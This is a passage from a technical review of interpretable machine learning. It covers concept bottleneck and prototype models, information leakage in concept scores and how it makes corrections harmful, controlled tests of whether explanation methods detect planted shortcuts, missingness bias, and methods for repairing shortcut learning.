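For birds, 340 images require at most about 38,000 attribute labels instead of more than half a million. Using the image model DINOv3 instead of CLIP raised the bird score to 0.89, above that of the model trained with full labels. But that model started from different image representations, so the comparison doesn't show that fewer labels are better. All four datasets also came with a suitable list of concepts, whereas a developer with a new task would have to write one.

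Koh and colleagues point out that concept labels can also save money. A doctor who already has to grade an X-ray may be able to note bone spurs at little extra cost, and the knee model needed far fewer X-rays to reach the same accuracy.

### Concepts defined by pictures

Even with expert labels, a score for "has stripes" may depend on the background or another pattern. The concept encoder is opaque, so users can't check this by reading the scores. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026) address this problem by combining concepts with prototypes in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*.

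One concept bottleneck model cuts an image into parts with a segmentation network. It compares each part with a set of learned prototypes and turns the similarities into probabilities. A table lists each prototype's picture and its concept values. Suppose a part has a 0.7 probability of matching a prototype with a "stripes" value of 0.9 and a 0.3 probability of matching one with a value of 0.1. The part's probability of having stripes is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The model rounds this to "yes" before it predicts the class.

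A developer can check whether each picture in the table shows the concepts listed beside it. If a prototype has the wrong concepts, changing its entry corrects every later prediction that uses it. The model recomputes each prototype's internal numbers from its picture so that the prototype doesn't contain information the picture doesn't show. Halfway through training, it also replaces each prototype with the closest real image part. Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of other leading concept models.

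The researchers guarantee that the masked parts of an image play no role in a prediction. But the segmentation network receives the whole image, so the background can still influence which parts it cuts out. The table also doesn't explain why a new image part matched a prototype. A neural network computes that match, and Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments with ProtoPNet showed that such a network can give high similarity scores to patches that don't look similar to people.

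### A language model with 33,000 concepts

Koh and colleagues' bird model had 112 concepts. Madsen and colleagues built Steerling-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters and more than 33,000 concepts. No suitable concept library existed, so they extracted hundreds of millions of short descriptions from documents and merged them into a standard list. They trained a model to label passages with these concepts and used it on more than a trillion tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes.

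The model's score for each possible next piece of text is the exact sum of contributions from the named concepts and a remainder that covers whatever they miss. Users can amplify or suppress a concept while the model writes, without retraining. They can also trace an output to parts of the prompt and to similar training data.

The concept layer accounts for 4 percent of the parameters, and Madsen and colleagues calculate that this share would fall below 1 percent in the largest models. With more training compute, the models predicted concepts more accurately and relied less on the unnamed remainder. The measured overhead includes training and running the model but not building the concept library. The concepts were also labeled automatically, so the exact sum shows how much a concept contributed but not whether its name is right.

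## Leakage in concept bottlenecks and its effect on corrections

A concept score can also contain information beyond the concept it is named after. Researchers call this leakage. Leakage can mislead people who read the explanation, and it can make a prediction worse when someone corrects a concept.

### A message hidden in a score

Suppose a concept bottleneck model has to tell zebras from tigers in a set of photographs split equally between the two, and its only concept is "striped chest". Suppose also that every animal in the set has a striped chest, so the true concept value is always 1. A model that used only this value would have to guess.

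Suppose the concept encoder gives zebras a score of 0.95 for stripes and tigers 0.51. Both scores round to "yes", so the model gets every concept right. A label predictor that answers "zebra" above 0.73 and "tiger" below it also gets every class right. A user would take 0.51 as doubt about the stripes, when in this model it means "tiger". If the user sees stripes in the photograph and changes the score to 1, the model's answer changes from "tiger", which was correct, to "zebra".

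Such a code can lower the total loss in joint training. For a concept that is present, the usual concept loss is the negative natural logarithm of the score, which is 0.05 for 0.95 and 0.67 for 0.51. Giving half of the photographs the lower score therefore raises the average concept loss by 0.31. But the label loss can fall from 0.69, the value for guessing between two classes, to almost zero. The total loss therefore falls as long as λ, the weight on the concept loss, is below about 2.2. A larger λ would favour a smaller gap, such as 0.95 and 0.90, which a label predictor with large weights can also use.

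### The early demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, trained versions of Koh and colleagues' knee models that had only one of the ten concepts. For comparison, they also predicted the arthritis grade from the true concept values. The root mean square errors were:

| Model | Each concept alone (range) | All ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
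| Joint | 0.44–0.50 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.56–0.76 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.58–0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.59–0.80 | 0.16 |

A joint model with one concept predicted the grade almost as well as one with all ten, and much better than the true value of that concept would allow. Its single score must have carried other information about the grade. For nine of the ten concepts, the sequential models also predicted the grade slightly better than the true value did. Their encoders had never been trained on the grades, so soft scores can evidently leak a little information even without such training.

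Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only safe choice. But their heat maps for the bird models were discouraging under both joint and independent training. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the one for "leg colour" did not cover the leg. They caution, however, that heat map methods may not suit concept models.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei and co-authors used the concepts "4" and "5" to predict whether a digit was odd or even, in a dataset without any 4s or 5s. Neither concept was ever present, yet the model's graded scores for them still helped to predict the answer. They suggest that if graded scores predict the label better than rounded ones, the concepts may not suit the task.

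Rounding the scores to yes or no removes much of the leakage. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) used artificial data whose concepts had no connection with the label. Graded scores still gave high accuracy, but rounding them lowered it to about 50 percent, as expected when concepts and label are unrelated. Mahinpei and co-authors warn that even after rounding, an encoder can still pass on information through its mistakes, for example by labelling most tigers "no stripes". But a user who looks at the photographs can at least notice those mistakes.

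### Measuring leakage

The usual measures rely on two quantities from information theory. Entropy, H(y), is the uncertainty about y, and equals one bit for two equally likely classes. Mutual information, I(a; y), is the amount by which knowing a reduces that uncertainty. Moreau and colleagues use two measures that Parisini and co-authors proposed in 2025. With cᵢ for the true value of a concept and ĉᵢ for the model's score, they are:

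- Task leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))
- Inter-concept leakage = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

In the zebra example, the true value of "striped chest" gives no information about the class, but the score gives one bit, so task leakage is 1, the maximum. If the model also had an accurate yes/no score for "hooves", inter-concept leakage would be 1 as well, because the "striped chest" score would show whether the animal has hooves and the true value of "striped chest" would not.

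In their news classifiers, Moreau and colleagues found that the two kinds of leakage tended to occur together and that task leakage was worst for poorly predicted concepts. Early in training, the score for "athletic performance" separated articles about technology, music and food from one another, although none of these topics has more to do with athletics than the others.

Subtracting one amount of information from another can hide leakage. An inaccurate encoder loses some of the information that a concept should give about the label, and this loss can cancel out what leaks in. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid the problem by asking what the predicted concepts add for someone who already knows all the true ones:

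I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They estimate this by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and predicted concepts together, then comparing their losses. On simulated data, the estimates generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage. Some estimates were negative, although the quantity itself cannot be, so small differences between models may be estimation error.

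A low leakage score can also be a bad sign, because concepts can't leak information into a prediction that doesn't depend on them. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. Average task leakage was 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck and 0.108 for the leakiest design, ProbCBM, which represents concepts by probability distributions. An energy-based design, ECBM, scored only 0.002 because it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts.

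*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses another test for leakage, one that needs no information theory. It retrains a model after shuffling the concept labels among the training images, so that the labels have no connection with the image or its class. Any accuracy above chance must then come from leakage. A label-free model leaked strongly, while the paper's own design showed no sign of leakage.

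### Exact sums and misleading names

Leakage can make a model's explanations misleading. In the example, the explanation for a zebra would attribute the prediction to a high score for "striped chest". The label predictor did use that score, but the name is wrong because the score distinguished two animals that both have stripes. An explanation can therefore describe the label predictor's calculation accurately and still misstate what the numbers mean. Someone who relies on the names can't reconstruct the model's reasoning.

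The other objection is that the effect of a correction on the prediction is hard to foresee, because replacing a concept's score removes the leaked information along with any error. When Moreau and colleagues corrected concepts in several news classifiers, one leaky design became less accurate and a label-free model barely changed. An independently trained model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly. Only their own design, f-CBM, improved consistently.

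According to Moreau and colleagues, Parisini and co-authors trace leakage to weak training on the concepts, an incomplete list of concepts, or a label predictor of the wrong form. For example, a label predictor that uses a weighted sum can't capture a disease indicated by moderate swelling but not by severe swelling, so joint training may distort the swelling score to compensate.

f-CBM replaces the weighted sum with a sum of learned curves, one for each pair of concept and class. It also adds a penalty for task leakage to the training loss. On the news data, the curves reduced task leakage by 30 percent and the penalty reduced it by 73 percent, from 0.279 to 0.075. The penalty lowered accuracy only from 98.2 to 98.0 percent. Results on birds were less impressive. With the smaller of two CLIP backbones, f-CBM classified 79.3 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 91.3 percent for an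 opaque model. With the larger one, plain independent training leaked less than f-CBM did. The true concept values in these tests also came mostly from automatic labelling, so low leakage doesn't prove that the scores match what people mean by the names.

### Incomplete concepts and benign leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. A list of concepts is complete if the input adds almost no information about the label once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. Most real lists are incomplete. For example, a model without the concept "scales" will struggle to recognise reptiles, and it cannot make up for the missing concept if it never leaks.

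In a demonstration using only 22 of the 112 bird attributes, an independently trained model identified 47.6 percent of the birds. A hybrid model, which adds 500 unnamed units to the concepts, identified 73.3 percent and predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model.

The missing attributes don't explain all of this difference. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) also reduced the list to 22 attributes, and a simple classifier given their true values was 84.9 percent accurate. Much of the non-leaky model's error on birds therefore comes from wrong concept scores, which unnamed units help to compensate for. The evidence that missing attributes cause the difference is stronger for their animal photographs, where they kept 9 of 85 attributes. The true values of those 9 gave only 76.2 percent accuracy, while models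 with room for additional information reached about 92 percent.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. For a hybrid model with unnamed units Z, they are:

- Sufficiency: I(Y; Z | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The unnamed units contain whatever the input reveals about the label beyond the concepts.
- Localisation: I(Y; Ĉᵢ | Z, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ), where −i means all concepts except i. The information that a concept adds about the label sits in its own score, where a correction can change it.

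If the unnamed units duplicated the score for "striped chest", for instance, correcting that score might have little effect, because the label predictor could still use the old value from those units.

Localisation is hard to enforce directly. Espinosa Zarlenga instead adds a full-correction loss to training, which penalises the model for predicting the wrong label after every concept score is replaced with its true value. Corrections normally have no effect on large hybrid models, but they worked well on those trained with a heavy weight on this loss. The loss even worked on an otherwise opaque network that had not been trained to predict concepts.

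He also argues that the hybrid model uses concepts much as a non-leaky one does. For each bird species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in the label predictor. The hybrid and non-leaky models shared 4.3 of the five on average, about as many as two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points. But the five largest weights may not account for most of the score. The other 500 or so units can together matter a great deal, and the hybrid model could hardly have been so much more accurate without them. He grants that its concepts explain only part of a prediction, but prefers a partial explanation of an accurate model to the same explanation of an inaccurate one.

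### A true correction that makes the prediction worse

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* that sufficiency and localisation don't make corrections safe.

A simplified knee model illustrates the proof. Severity is 1 point for bone spurs plus 3 points for a narrowed joint, and each finding occurs independently in half of the patients. The model has a named concept only for bone spurs. Its single unnamed unit is 0 if the model's bone-spur score matches the actual narrowing (both present or both absent) and 1 if they differ. The label predictor computes whether the joint is narrowed from the score and the unit together.

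Suppose a patient has bone spurs but no narrowing, and the model misses the spurs:

| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bone spurs | 0 (wrong) | 1 (right) |
| Unnamed unit | 0 | 0 |
| Narrowing, as worked out | 0 (right) | 1 (wrong) |
| Predicted severity | 0 | 4 |
| True severity | 1 | 1 |
| Squared error | 1 | 9 |

Correcting the bone spur score does not change the unnamed unit, which was computed from the old, mistaken score. Combining that unit with the corrected score gives the wrong answer about the joint.

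In general, let p be the share of patients whose bone spurs the model gets wrong, and b the number of points for narrowing. Corrections raise the average squared error from p to b²p. Localisation holds exactly, and sufficiency falls short by −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p), which approaches zero as p does. If p is small enough and b is large enough, both conditions can hold to any desired precision while the average harm exceeds any chosen limit.

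The harm can exceed any chosen limit only if the severity scale grows too. As a fraction of the variance in severity, it stays below 4p. The greater worry for a user is that every correction of a real mistake makes the prediction worse, however rare mistakes are.

Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that his conditions describe the concept representations and not the label predictor, so they can't guarantee useful corrections by themselves. The full-correction loss would discourage the fault in this example, because the model would have a lower loss if its unnamed unit stored the narrowing directly.

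### Correcting only some of the concepts

Few users will check 50 or more concepts, and the full-correction loss doesn't measure what happens when they correct only a few. A different, hypothetical knee model might add one point each for bone spurs and a narrowed joint, both named concepts. If it misses a patient's spurs and reports a narrowing that isn't there, its total of 1 is right by luck. Correcting only the spurs raises the total to 2, which is wrong, and correcting the narrowing as well brings it back to 1.

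Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as the average loss after the corrections minus the average loss before them. They add a further penalty to training, based on the loss ℓ:

average of max(0, ℓ(S and one more concept corrected) − ℓ(S corrected))

The average is over training examples and randomly chosen sets S and next concepts. The penalty is zero when another correction helps or makes no difference. The penalty can change the unnamed units and the label predictor but not the concept scores, since otherwise the model might reduce it by predicting the concepts less accurately.

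They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 attributes, training three hybrid models for each list. They then corrected the attributes in 512 random orders. With ordinary training, correcting all 50 raised the average loss by 0.0198. With the full-correction loss, it lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2 percent of the orders, at least one stage was still worse than making no corrections. Adding the new penalty reduced that share to 51.4 percent and cut the greatest harm at any partly corrected stage from 0.0054 to 0.0004 on average. Accuracy before corrections stayed at about 78 percent.

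These harms were common but small. A rise of 0.0054 in this loss means the probability given to the correct species typically falls by about half a percent of its value. The researchers counted any rise above 0.00000001 as harmful. However, the figures are averages over all test photographs, so corrections to a particular photograph could do much more damage. The concept scores were also slightly less accurate than with ordinary training.

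Harm was greater when the list of attributes left more of the differences between species unexplained. In simulated data, harm after full correction and the share of harmful orders followed the same pattern. In these data, 84 percent of the orders were harmful with ordinary training, and adding the new penalty to the full-correction loss reduced the greatest partial harm by up to 99.7 percent. Real users wouldn't choose concepts at random, but Verghese and colleagues leave other orders to future work.

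### Updating the unnamed units

In the bone-spur example, the correction did harm because the unnamed unit stayed fixed. In Marcou and colleagues' model, correcting a concept also adjusts the unnamed units that vary with it. This extends the approach of Hoffmann, Laguna and colleagues, whose component adjusts related concepts when one is corrected.

With 22 bird attributes and 20 unnamed units, this model was 68.2 percent accurate before corrections, compared with 49.0 percent for a similar model without unnamed units. Correcting all 22 attributes raised its accuracy above 90 percent. The full-correction loss was still necessary for larger models. Without it, corrections hardly changed the accuracy of a model with 500 unnamed units.

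Marcou and colleagues report average accuracy as the number of corrections grows, which doesn't show how often a particular set of corrections lowers accuracy. The method also depends on the relationships that the model learns. If an unnamed unit varies little with the corrected concept for a given image, the correction will barely change that unit, even if it was computed from the same mistake.

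## Controlled tests of whether explanations find known faults

Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary neural network uses for its predictions, so there is usually no correct answer to compare an explanation with. In a controlled test, researchers create one by either training a model to have a particular fault or using artificial images whose parts they can remove one at a time. They then score explanations against what they know. Hoffmann and colleagues' test with compressed bird photographs was of this kind, but covered only ProtoPNet. Other researchers have put many methods through the same test.

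### Faults in the data, the model and the input

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) tested 15 feature attribution methods on image classifiers with four planted faults. The 15 included KernelSHAP and LIME but not Anchors, DiCE, prototype networks or concept bottlenecks.

The researchers created one fault, a shortcut, by placing every bird in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. The trained model could tell empty sky from empty bamboo with 97 percent accuracy, so it had learned the backgrounds, and a faithful heat map should mark them. The researchers compared the maps with two reference answers, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. The stricter reference marked the whole background and none of the animal. KernelSHAP scored 0.58, LIME 0.59 and most other methods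 between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The other reference weighted the background by the same method's map for a picture without an animal. All the methods scored at least 0.78, but this comparison is more lenient because it partly checks a method against its own output. The researchers concluded that the methods can diagnose a background shortcut.

The other faults were harder to see:

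- Wrong labels: the researchers switched the labels of 10 percent of the training images. The map for a mislabelled image had a similarity of 0.73 to 0.99 to the map from a model trained with the correct label.
- Damaged model: they reset a trained network's weights layer by layer, starting at the top. Guided Backpropagation and several related methods kept producing almost the same maps, although the network had lost what it had learned.
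- Unfamiliar input: they gave pictures of clothing to models trained on digits, animals or everyday objects. Many maps looked like those of a model trained on clothing, although most methods ranked the pixels in an almost unrelated order. For plain gradients and the digit model, the visual similarity was 0.70 and the rank correlation 0.001.

In a separate study, 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling dog-breed classifiers. They saw predictions with maps from plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model. The median ratings for the three methods were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 for one that used the image background as a shortcut. Most participants noticed that the shortcut model's maps did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended the model. They rejected a model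 trained on wrong labels more firmly, mainly because they could see that its predictions were wrong. People who can't judge the predictions themselves might rely more on the maps.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In these tests, the researchers knew where in the image to look. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked what happens when the investigator doesn't know in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained models on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs, and linked one class to a signal, which was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty if adding the signal switched more than 85 percent of other images to that class, and as sound if every signal switched fewer than 10 percent.

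The study tested four gradient-based attribution methods, influence functions and TCAV, but none of the five methods compared here. Influence functions rank training images by their effect on a prediction. TCAV, which is related to concept bottlenecks, measures how much a trained model's prediction depends on a user-defined concept.

When an image contained the tag, the heat maps for the faulty models did mark it. Unfortunately, so did the maps for sound models. These figures give the similarity of each map to a reference that marks only the tag:

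| Task and model | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age, faulty | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Bone age, sound | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, faulty | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, sound | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, plain gradients highlighted the tag slightly more clearly for the model that ignored it than for the model that relied on it. A developer who sees a highlighted tag therefore still has to add or remove the tag and rerun the model to check whether it uses the tag.

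To imitate an investigator who has no tagged images, the researchers compared the faulty and sound models' maps for untagged images. They took similar maps as a sign that the method would give no warning. For three of the four methods, the similarity was only 0.32 to 0.42, roughly what the researchers call weak, so the maps did differ. But a developer normally has no sound model for comparison, and a map of an untagged X-ray can't show a tag.

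The heat maps did not reliably reveal the background blur even when the researchers knew about it. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it did not detect the blur. When they tested only the ordinary concepts for the task, TCAV's results for faulty and sound models were statistically indistinguishable. TCAV gave false alarms less often than the heat maps did.

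Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people to rate dog-breed models, and warned one group about possible shortcuts. Without any explanation, the median rating of a faulty model was 4 out of 5 in both groups. Among unwarned participants, the median was 3 for those who saw SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. With a warning, it fell to 2 for TCAV and stayed at 3 for the other two. The researchers conclude that no method led unwarned participants to reject a faulty model. The explanations made people more doubtful, but influence functions lowered the unwarned group's rating of a sound model as much as that of a faulty one.

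### From confirming a shortcut to discovering one

A developer who suspects a particular shortcut can choose images that contain it and check whether that region is highlighted. Discovering an unknown shortcut requires the developer to come across such an image, notice the highlighted region and realise that it is irrelevant. The horse watermark appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures, so someone who looked at 20 random ones would have a 99 percent chance of seeing it. If only one picture in a hundred had carried it, the chance would have been 18 percent. Developers may also overlook a blur even if it is in every picture.

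*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some post-hoc explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. It proposes a way to score this ability for all types of explanation.

Other researchers look for the shortcut in the training images. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) trained a network to distinguish sheep from cows after adding a red square to the training pictures of sheep. The network then often classified sheep without the square as cows. In one of these pictures, Grad-CAM, a common heat map method, highlighted the sheep. It could not have highlighted the square, which wasn't in the picture.

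Their method compares the test image with each training image:

similarity = cos(∇L_test, ∇L_train)

Here ∇L is the direction of parameter change that would increase the model's error on that image. A high similarity means training the model to do better on one image should also help with the other. The method then calculates how each pixel of the training image affects this similarity. For the misclassified sheep, the most influential training images were sheep with the red square, and the maps highlighted the square.

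In a check on a different dataset, the researchers kept only the most influential 20 percent of a training image's pixels and trained the model for one more step on the reduced image. This lowered the error on the test image by 0.08 on average, while keeping a random 20 percent raised it by 0.08. The sheep experiment shows that the method can expose a shortcut absent from the test image, but a bright red square is easy to recognise. The study did not test any of the five methods.

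Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, use a model's mistakes to look for shortcuts it has learned. They split the model's internal activations into candidate concepts, each illustrated by image patches. For every misclassified picture, they calculate a change in the activations that would move the prediction towards the right class, and record which concepts the change switches on or off. If a concept is a shortcut, the change should switch it on when the model has missed a member of the class, and off when the model has wrongly included a picture. For example, if "sea background" switches on for 8 of 10 missed waterbirds and off for 6 of 10 landbirds mistaken for waterbirds, its score is (0.8 + 0.6)/2 = 0.7, above the researchers' threshold of 0.55.

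In a standard test with birds, concepts above the threshold were mostly background. The results were weaker for celebrity photographs, where the model had to recognise blond hair and the shortcut was gender. Among statistically significant cases, the flagged concepts' correlation with gender averaged only 0.16, compared with 0.12 for the others. The method needs labelled pictures that the model gets wrong and a person who can interpret the patches, but it needs no labels for the shortcut. It is a post-hoc method related to concept bottlenecks, and the study did not compare it with any of the five methods.

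Developers can look through all of a prototype network's prototypes, so they can spot a possible shortcut without having to choose the right test image. Turbé and colleagues did this for ProtoFM's bird model and found one prototype that responded to text in the pictures, such as signatures. They called it a potential bias; confirming it would require a test that removes the text.

### Artificial birds with removable parts

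Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, devised a test that covers both post-hoc and built-in explanations. They generated 50,500 pictures of 50 artificial bird species, each with its own combination of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings. A computer can redraw any picture without one of these parts, so the researchers can measure how much each part matters to the model. They then translate every explanation into importance scores for the parts, for instance by adding up a heat map's values over the beak. Each explanation gets three scores between 0 and 1:

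- Completeness is high if the parts marked as important are enough for the prediction, removing them changes it, and the explanation leaves out irrelevant parts.
- Correctness is (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the average rank correlation between the explanation's importance scores and the effects of removing each part. A random ranking scores about 0.5, and a completely reversed one scores 0.
- Contrast tests whether the explanation changes with the class in question. If a bird shares its beak and tail with one species and its feet and wings with another, the explanation for each species should favour the parts it shares. Guessing gives about 0.5.

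The researchers tested 24 combinations of model and explanation method. They included LIME but not SHAP, and ProtoPNet was the only prototype network. The table shows some of their results, along with later results for ProtoPNet from *Revisiting FunnyBirds evaluation framework for prototypical parts networks* (Opłatek, Rymarczyk and Zieliński, 2024) and for ProtoFM from Turbé and colleagues. The post-hoc methods explain a ResNet-50. RISE is a post-hoc method that covers random areas of the image. BagNet is a built-in design that scores small patches separately and adds up the results.

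| Explanation | Completeness | Correctness | Contrast | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.86 | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| RISE | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| LIME | 0.86 | – | – | – |
| BagNet | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| ProtoPNet, original result | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ProtoPNet, code corrected | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
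| ProtoPNet, similarity maps | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| ProtoFM | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.88 |

LIME has only one score because the version tested marks regions as important or not, without ranking them.

ProtoPNet's original correctness of 0.24 corresponds to a correlation of −0.52, so the parts it presented as most important tended to matter least. Opłatek and colleagues found an error in the published code, and fixing it raised correctness to 0.75. They also objected to scoring ProtoPNet by the rectangles it draws around matching areas, since one rectangle can cover almost the whole bird. Using the underlying similarity maps instead raised correctness to 0.83, higher than any of the original 24 combinations. Contrast improved less, so ProtoPNet's explanations still distinguish poorly between species.

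The original results suggested that a well-known built-in method was far less faithful than ordinary post-hoc heat maps, but a programming error caused much of that gap.

Turbé and colleagues report a mean of 0.92 for ProtoFM and state that it beats all 24 original combinations. But their mean includes the model's accuracy and its independence from the background, which the original formula leaves out. BagNet scores higher than ProtoFM with either formula. Its mean is 0.94 with theirs and 0.90 with the original, which gives ProtoFM 0.88. Other prototype networks do worse than ProtoFM with the original formula. ProtoViT's mean is 0.78, and PIP-Net, which scores zero for contrast, has a mean of 0.40.

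The choice of network can matter as much as the choice of explanation. Grad-CAM's mean was 0.69 for ResNet-50 but 0.86 for the older VGG16. Hesse and colleagues also warn that comparisons between types of explanation are not entirely fair, because a prototype or a heat map can be converted into importance scores in more than one way.

They examined two methods more closely. In a sample of 1,000 image patches that ProtoPNet had matched with prototypes, only 510 shared a bird part with the prototype's own patch, and about a quarter of all test patches touched no part of the bird. They also tested a counterfactual method for images, loosely related to DiCE, which swaps regions between pictures of two species until the prediction changes. Even when the birds differed in one part and had the same pose, it made an average of 1.65 swaps between regions that did not show the same part. They did not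 give this method the three scores.

FunnyBirds tests whether explanations identify the parts that a mostly sound model uses. Nearly all the models ignored the background, so the scores don't show which explanations would reveal a background shortcut. Removing one part at a time can also underestimate the importance of parts that can substitute for each other, such as the horse and the watermark.

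### What deletion does to the input

Removing part of a photograph usually means replacing it with something else. A deletion test might cover a region with a black square, but such squares are rare in the training images. The model's output may therefore change because of the square and not because the region mattered.

In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a model correctly classifies as "tumour". When they cover irrelevant areas, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. Researchers call this distortion missingness bias. It affects LIME and SHAP, which rely on altered inputs, and can also affect the test used to judge them. If covering any area pushes the model towards "healthy", even a randomly chosen area will appear to have supported "tumour".

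Missingness bias is usually measured by comparing how often the model predicts each class before and after masking:

bias = Σ q(c) × ln[q(c)/p(c)]

where p(c) is the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) is the share of masked inputs. If the model calls half of the complete scans healthy but 80 percent of the masked ones, the bias is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19. A value of zero doesn't prove that masking is harmless, since mistakes in opposite directions can cancel out.

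Hesse and colleagues avoided the problem by removing parts from half of their training images, so the models had already seen birds with missing parts. Other remedies fill the gap with realistic content or change the network so that it can ignore missing regions. All of these take extra work, and someone who can only query a finished model cannot retrain it.

Sridhar and colleagues instead correct the model's output. Their method, MCal, leaves the model unchanged and converts its class scores z into Wz + b. It chooses W and b so that the corrected prediction for a masked input matches the original prediction for the complete input as often as possible. With two classes, MCal has only six numbers to learn, and training can reliably find the best ones. On eight medical datasets of images, text and tables, MCal often reduced the bias more than retraining or redesigning the model did. On brain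 scans, the features that LIME and SHAP ranked highest preserved the prediction better on their own after the correction.

MCal needs the model's class scores, which some commercial systems don't provide, and it can overfit when there are many classes. It is also trained to restore the model's original answer even when the mask covers the tumour itself, which should make a sound model less confident. The resulting explanation describes the corrected model, not the original, as it does when a classifier is converted into a concept bottleneck.

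### Methods that the tests leave out

None of these studies tested Anchors, DiCE or a concept bottleneck model. The 2020 tests and the work on missingness bias included SHAP, and FunnyBirds included prototype networks, but none of the studies evaluated both.

Separate experiments only partly fill the gap. Ignatiev and colleagues used a logic solver to check anchors, but this didn't show whether the rules would help someone find a planted fault. Koh and colleagues' experiment with reshuffled backgrounds didn't show whether a developer would have noticed the shortcut from the concept scores. These experiments also used different tasks and measures, so their results can't be used to rank the methods.

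FunnyBirds could test more of these methods. Its 26 kinds of beak, eyes, feet, tail and wings could serve as labelled concepts for a concept bottleneck. An anchor made of bird parts could get a completeness score but not a correctness score, because an anchor doesn't rank its conditions. DiCE would need a different task, such as finding which part to swap to turn one species into another. A planted fault in loan data would suit SHAP, Anchors and DiCE better, but it would exclude prototype networks that compare image patches.

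## Using explanations to repair a model

To stop a model from using a shortcut, such as a watermark on horse pictures, a developer first has to identify it. With a post-hoc explanation such as a heat map, the developer has to infer what the shortcut is, check the guess by editing pictures, and then change the training data or the training procedure. In a prototype network or a concept bottleneck model, the watermark may be a prototype or a named concept, which the developer can delete or train the model to avoid. Deletion is quicker, but the developer often has to retrain the model anyway.

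### Five repairs for image classifiers

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five ways to repair an image classifier that has learned a shortcut. Three of them build on post-hoc explanation methods:

- P-ClArC finds the direction in the model's internal numbers that corresponds to the shortcut, then gives every picture the same value along it. Later layers can no longer use the shortcut, but they also lose useful information if a proper feature lies in a similar direction.
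- RR-ClArC retrains the model with a penalty on how much its output changes along that direction.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) adds counterfactual pictures to the training data and retrains the model.

The other two methods group pictures by class and by whether they contain the shortcut, so horses without the watermark form one group. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of pictures from each group. Group DRO retrains the model with more weight on the groups where its errors are largest.

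All of these methods except CFKD need to know which pictures contain the shortcut. Delzer and Bender tried each of the four with the true labels and with labels from SpRAy, the technique of clustering heat maps that exposed the aeroplane padding. They used five datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | dark or bright square | brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | smiling or not | opacity of an added watermark |
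| CelebA Blond | blond or not | gender |
| Camelyon17 | healthy tissue or breast cancer metastases | colour cast that differs between two hospitals |
| Follicles | early or growing ovarian follicle | size of the follicle |

They used all 1,507 Follicles images but deliberately kept the other datasets small, with 800 training and 200 validation images each. The smallest groups in these datasets had only eight training and two validation images. They measured success mainly by averaging the accuracies of the four groups, so that a rare group counted as much as a common one.

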